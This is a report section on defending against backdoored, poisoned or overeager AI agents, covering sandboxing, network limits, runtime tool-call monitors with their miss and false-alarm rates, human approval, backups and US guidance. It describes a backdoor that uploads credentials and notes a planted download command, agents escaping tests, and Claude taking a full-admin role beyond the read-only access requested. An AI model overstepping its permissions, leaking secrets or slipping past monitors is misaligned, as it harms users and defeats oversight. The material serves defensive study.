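| Safeguard | Origins it helps against | Main cost | Who can apply it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening training data and recording its source | Planted and absorbed | Slower data collection, and some useful text lost | Whoever trains the model |
| Checking where the weights came from | Planted | Fewer models to choose from | Anyone who downloads a model, and sites that host them |
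| Few permissions and no unneeded secrets | All three | Some tasks stop until someone grants access | Whoever deploys the agent |
| Isolation | All three | Set-up work, and some tools stop working | The agent's maker and whoever deploys it |
| Approved network destinations only | All three, for leaks and downloads | Web research and software installation need exceptions | The agent's maker and whoever deploys it |
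| Screening each action | All three, if the screener recognises the harm | Delays and false alarms | The agent's maker, or anyone running the agent |
| Human approval before irreversible steps | All three, if the person notices the harm | Interruptions | The user or the user's employer |
| Backups | All three, for lost or altered files | Storage and recovery time | Whoever owns the files |

### Tracing the data and the weights

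Screening training data will miss some hostile text, as Graf and colleagues found. If someone later discovers a poisoned dataset, a record of sources can help them find the models that learned from it. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agent Systems*, a round-up of more than 80 responses to CAISI's request for information, includes several proposals for these records. The audience-measurement company Nielsen suggested "Data Nutrition Labels", and the internet company Cloudflare suggested cryptographic proof of where data came from. Such proof identifies the supplier but does not show that the data is harmless. It also doesn't address bad habits a model learned from the way its practice tasks were scored.

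Someone who downloads a model can check that the files match the ones its publisher released. This would expose a copy that someone else had tampered with, but not the attack in *SilentCall*, where the publisher is the attacker and the files match. *Recommendations for Securing and Promoting AI Agents* (Hayum, Egan and Withers, 2026) suggests that cloud companies could sign a statement identifying the open-weight model that ran on their machines. After a leak, an investigator would then at least know which model to examine.

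### Limiting what an agent can reach

An agent cannot leak a password it cannot read. In Codex, OpenAI lets users make chosen files, such as those holding local secrets, unreadable to the agent while it keeps editing the rest of the project. A company can also give an agent its own short-lived key to a single system, which limits what a thief could do with a stolen key.

Permissions are harder to restrict when the task requires a dangerous one. An agent that tidies a folder needs permission to delete files, which also lets it delete a file the user wanted to keep. Agents also sometimes choose broader permissions than the task needs. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an Anthropic employee asking Claude to set up read-only access to billing. Claude chose a role with full administrative control, which an automated check caught.

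Isolation restricts what an agent can reach, which is meant to contain any damage. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, when Codex runs on a user's machine, the operating system confines it, typically to the current project folder, and network access is off by default. Under one common setting, Codex works freely within these limits and asks before going beyond them. Users can also remove the limits with a setting OpenAI calls "danger-full-access".

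OpenAI's *Sandbox security* recommends that developers who build their own agents use isolated computing environments, such as virtual machines, and separate environments for users whose data must not mix. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, told CAISI that virtual machines are safer than containers, a lighter form of isolation, because containers share the core of the host's operating system.

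Limiting the agent's network access to the company's own servers would have stopped the harm in the case of the engineer's log folder, because the planted command could not have downloaded the stranger's script. The limits should also cover name lookups, since asking another machine to translate a web address sends a request outside the system. The list of approved destinations needs to be narrow because, as Anthropic points out, sending the same code to a repository can be routine or a leak, depending on who can see that repository. Network limits don't protect local files from deletion.

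Some work needs the internet only briefly. According to OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, set-up scripts in the cloud version of Codex run with full internet access, so they can install the software a project needs. The agent then starts work with access off. OpenAI advises users who turn access back on to allow only the necessary domains and methods, and to review the agent's work log.

The usual objection to strict isolation is that people remove it because it makes agents less useful. Anthropic calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability, and anything that needs the network or the host machine breaks the isolation. Anthropic's usage figures suggest that many people will trade safety for convenience. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule letting some shell commands run without approval,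 and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks off. These figures reflect impatience with approval requests more than with isolation, and they don't measure how much work isolation prevents.

How much usefulness an agent loses when it is isolated depends on the task. An agent can tidy logs without internet access, but a research agent can do little without it. In *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security says agents can automate repetitive, well-defined and low-risk tasks. These are also the easiest tasks to isolate. Hayum and colleagues expect most users to skip any protection that takes manual effort, so they want developers to build in safe settings from the start.

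### Screening each action

Pallakonda and colleagues built a runtime monitor that checks tool calls in two stages and doesn't need access to the model's weights. First, a small classifier with 66 million parameters labels each call as safe, warning or critical in about 4 milliseconds. The researchers trained it on 11,671 labelled calls, none of which contained the *SilentCall* payload. Suspicious calls then go to a slower, general-purpose language model, which uses the conversation to assess whether the user's request justifies the call.

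The researchers tested several versions on 10,007 command-line calls. The column of daily false alarms gives the number expected if an agent makes 1,000 legitimate calls a day.

| Version | Malicious calls caught | Legitimate calls flagged | False alarms a day | Average time per call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 100% | 16.35% | 164 | 4 ms |
| Warning and critical calls go to Qwen3.5-2B | 100% | 4.45% | 45 | 764 ms |
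| Critical calls go to Qwen3.5-2B | 100% | 1.73% | 17 | 520 ms |
| Critical calls go to gpt-5-nano | 100% | 0.67% | 7 | 1,990 ms |
| Critical calls go to Qwen3.5-0.8B | 99.94% | 0.73% | 7 | 658 ms |

Pallakonda and colleagues recommend the version with 1.73% false alarms, whose judge is an open model that a company can run itself. About 17 false alarms a day per agent is manageable for a company with one agent but not for a company with hundreds. If a backdoor fired once a month, whoever checked the alarms would see more than 500 false ones for each real one. The smallest judge did slightly worse than no judge because it cleared two malicious calls that the classifier had flagged.

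All the malicious calls carried the same payload, an upload of credentials to one address. The 100% detection rate therefore applies only to that upload, which the monitor caught in many different conversations. Its detection rate for other payloads is unknown. The false-alarm rate is better supported because the legitimate calls included thousands of different commands, though all came from software work.

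The delay would probably be shorter in ordinary use. The published percentages imply that about a third of the test calls were malicious, and all of those went to the judge. Without an attack, about 16% of calls would go to the judge instead of 43%, which would cut the average delay from 520 to roughly 200 milliseconds.

Anthropic's auto mode for Claude Code has a similar design. A fast filter checks each action that could do serious damage, and the classifier reasons at length only about those the filter flags. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision. Anthropic reports that auto mode blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by employees. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send out data and 17% of 52 dangerous actions that Claude had attempted in real sessions. With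 so few real cases, the true miss rate for such actions could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to. For example, it might treat a request to clean something up as permission to overwrite a project's history. Harm by uncompromised agents may therefore be the hardest kind to screen, because the action takes the user's request too far, whereas a planted upload of passwords has no connection to the request.

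Scams that a model learned in training pose a different problem for a screener, because a call to a fraudulent trading service may match what the user requested. The general guardrails that Chen and colleagues tried missed nearly all scam addresses, so a screener also needs a database of known malicious sites. Boisvert and colleagues' backdoored agents also got past guardrails that judged each action on its own. Both newer designs take the user's request into account, but no one has published a test of either on a range of backdoors.

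Anthropic has since tightened its classifier. After the safety company Apollo Research tested the classifier with synthetic attacks, Anthropic gave it more information about its surroundings, and the share of those attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. The classifier now also has a rule never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, so a user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. OpenAI offers an agent that reviews some of Codex's approval requests, but by default those requests still go to the user.

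These screeners are also AI models. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that US agencies cautioned in October against relying on AI alone to restrain the models that companies test. Chris Painter, president of the nonprofit evaluator METR, told Congress that frontier companies rely on it almost entirely because the tests produce too much data for people to read. Checking agents one at a time can also miss harm that comes from their interactions. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit focused on risks from advanced technology, warned CAISI that this can happen even when each agent follows its rules.

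### Do people read approval requests?

Claude Code users accept 97% of permission requests, according to Anthropic. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the company tested whether people would refuse a dangerous one. It recruited 1,053 paid testers and, partway through a coding session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while auto mode blocked the same command in 937 cases (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

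The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than someone whose files were at risk. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in showing that its automated check does better. But the gap is very large, and a backdoor like *SilentCall* would exploit the same weakness. Pallakonda and colleagues expect users to review a new agent's calls at first, then switch to automatic approval if the results are consistently correct. A model that behaves well until a certain date would give users plenty of time to make that switch.

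Routine human review also added little to the automated check. Testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, so adding their review would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

People may oversee an agent better if they are asked to make fewer, more important decisions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of those rejections probably reflect taste rather than safety concerns, but they show that users read plans before answering. The agent also has to ask about the actions that matter. Hayum and colleagues say that an agent that takes 50 actions and presents 3 for approval offers "an illusion of oversight". They recommend fixed criteria for when an agent must ask, because an agent left to decide for itself may choose badly.

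Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. A company could let software screen routine calls and require human approval for irreversible steps, such as transferring money or deleting a database.

### Undoing what gets through

Backups make some of those steps reversible. They help whether a poisoner or an overeager agent deleted the files, as long as the agent isn't permitted to delete the backups too. Anthropic lets Claude Code edit files inside a project without consulting auto mode's classifier, partly because people can review the changes later through version control, which keeps earlier copies of each file. Before a command that could discard unsaved work runs, the classifier now receives information about which changes are not yet recorded in version control.

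A company can also have an agent stop at something reversible, such as a draft email or a proposed code change. Sending the email or accepting the change takes a person a little time, but it lets them check the work when that matters most, just before the email goes out or the code changes.

Li and colleagues at Perplexity warn that recovery mechanisms may repeat an agent's earlier actions or apply old results to a system that has since changed. Backups also can't undo a leak. The owner can replace a stolen password, but can't make a stolen customer list private again.

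### Recommendations to CAISI and the guidance since

In its January request, NIST asked about permissions, monitoring, human approval and how far developers had got with undoing an agent's unwanted actions. The Technology Policy Institute found that respondents most often recommended combining few permissions with isolation and controls on the running agent. Perplexity, the security company CrowdStrike and others asked for at least one layer of fixed rules outside the model. Several companies wanted more human oversight when the stakes were higher.

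Respondents were more divided over how demanding any official guidance should be. Trade associations asked for voluntary guidance, and one representing app developers warned that rules designed around the largest companies could shut out small ones. The most common request was to extend existing security frameworks to agents instead of writing new ones. In their official summary, Riggs and colleagues report that respondents also wanted the government to help companies share information about threats.

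The most detailed federal guidance since then is NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (October 2026). ("Super intelligence" is now the US government's preferred term for AI.) The agencies recommend limiting each agent's access to what its task requires, using each computing environment only once, and sending any necessary network traffic through a monitored gateway, with a strict list of approved destinations where possible. They also want companies to be able to shut an agent down quickly, and to assume that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in the companies' security.

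The practices are voluntary and mainly address organisations that train or test highly capable agents, though the agencies say the practices may also apply to companies that deploy them. The agencies wrote them in response to agents escaping from tests during one summer, rather than to backdoors, but the same limits would restrict a backdoored agent. A small company that runs a downloaded model would have to work out for itself which practices it can afford.

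More guidance may follow. NIST's November bulletin, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), lists areas for future work that include updating the agency's general guidelines on responding to security incidents and clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), a draft of NIST's new taxonomy, describes ways to manage the consequences of attacks as well as the attacks themselves. But CAISI's part in this work is uncertain. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) reported that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.
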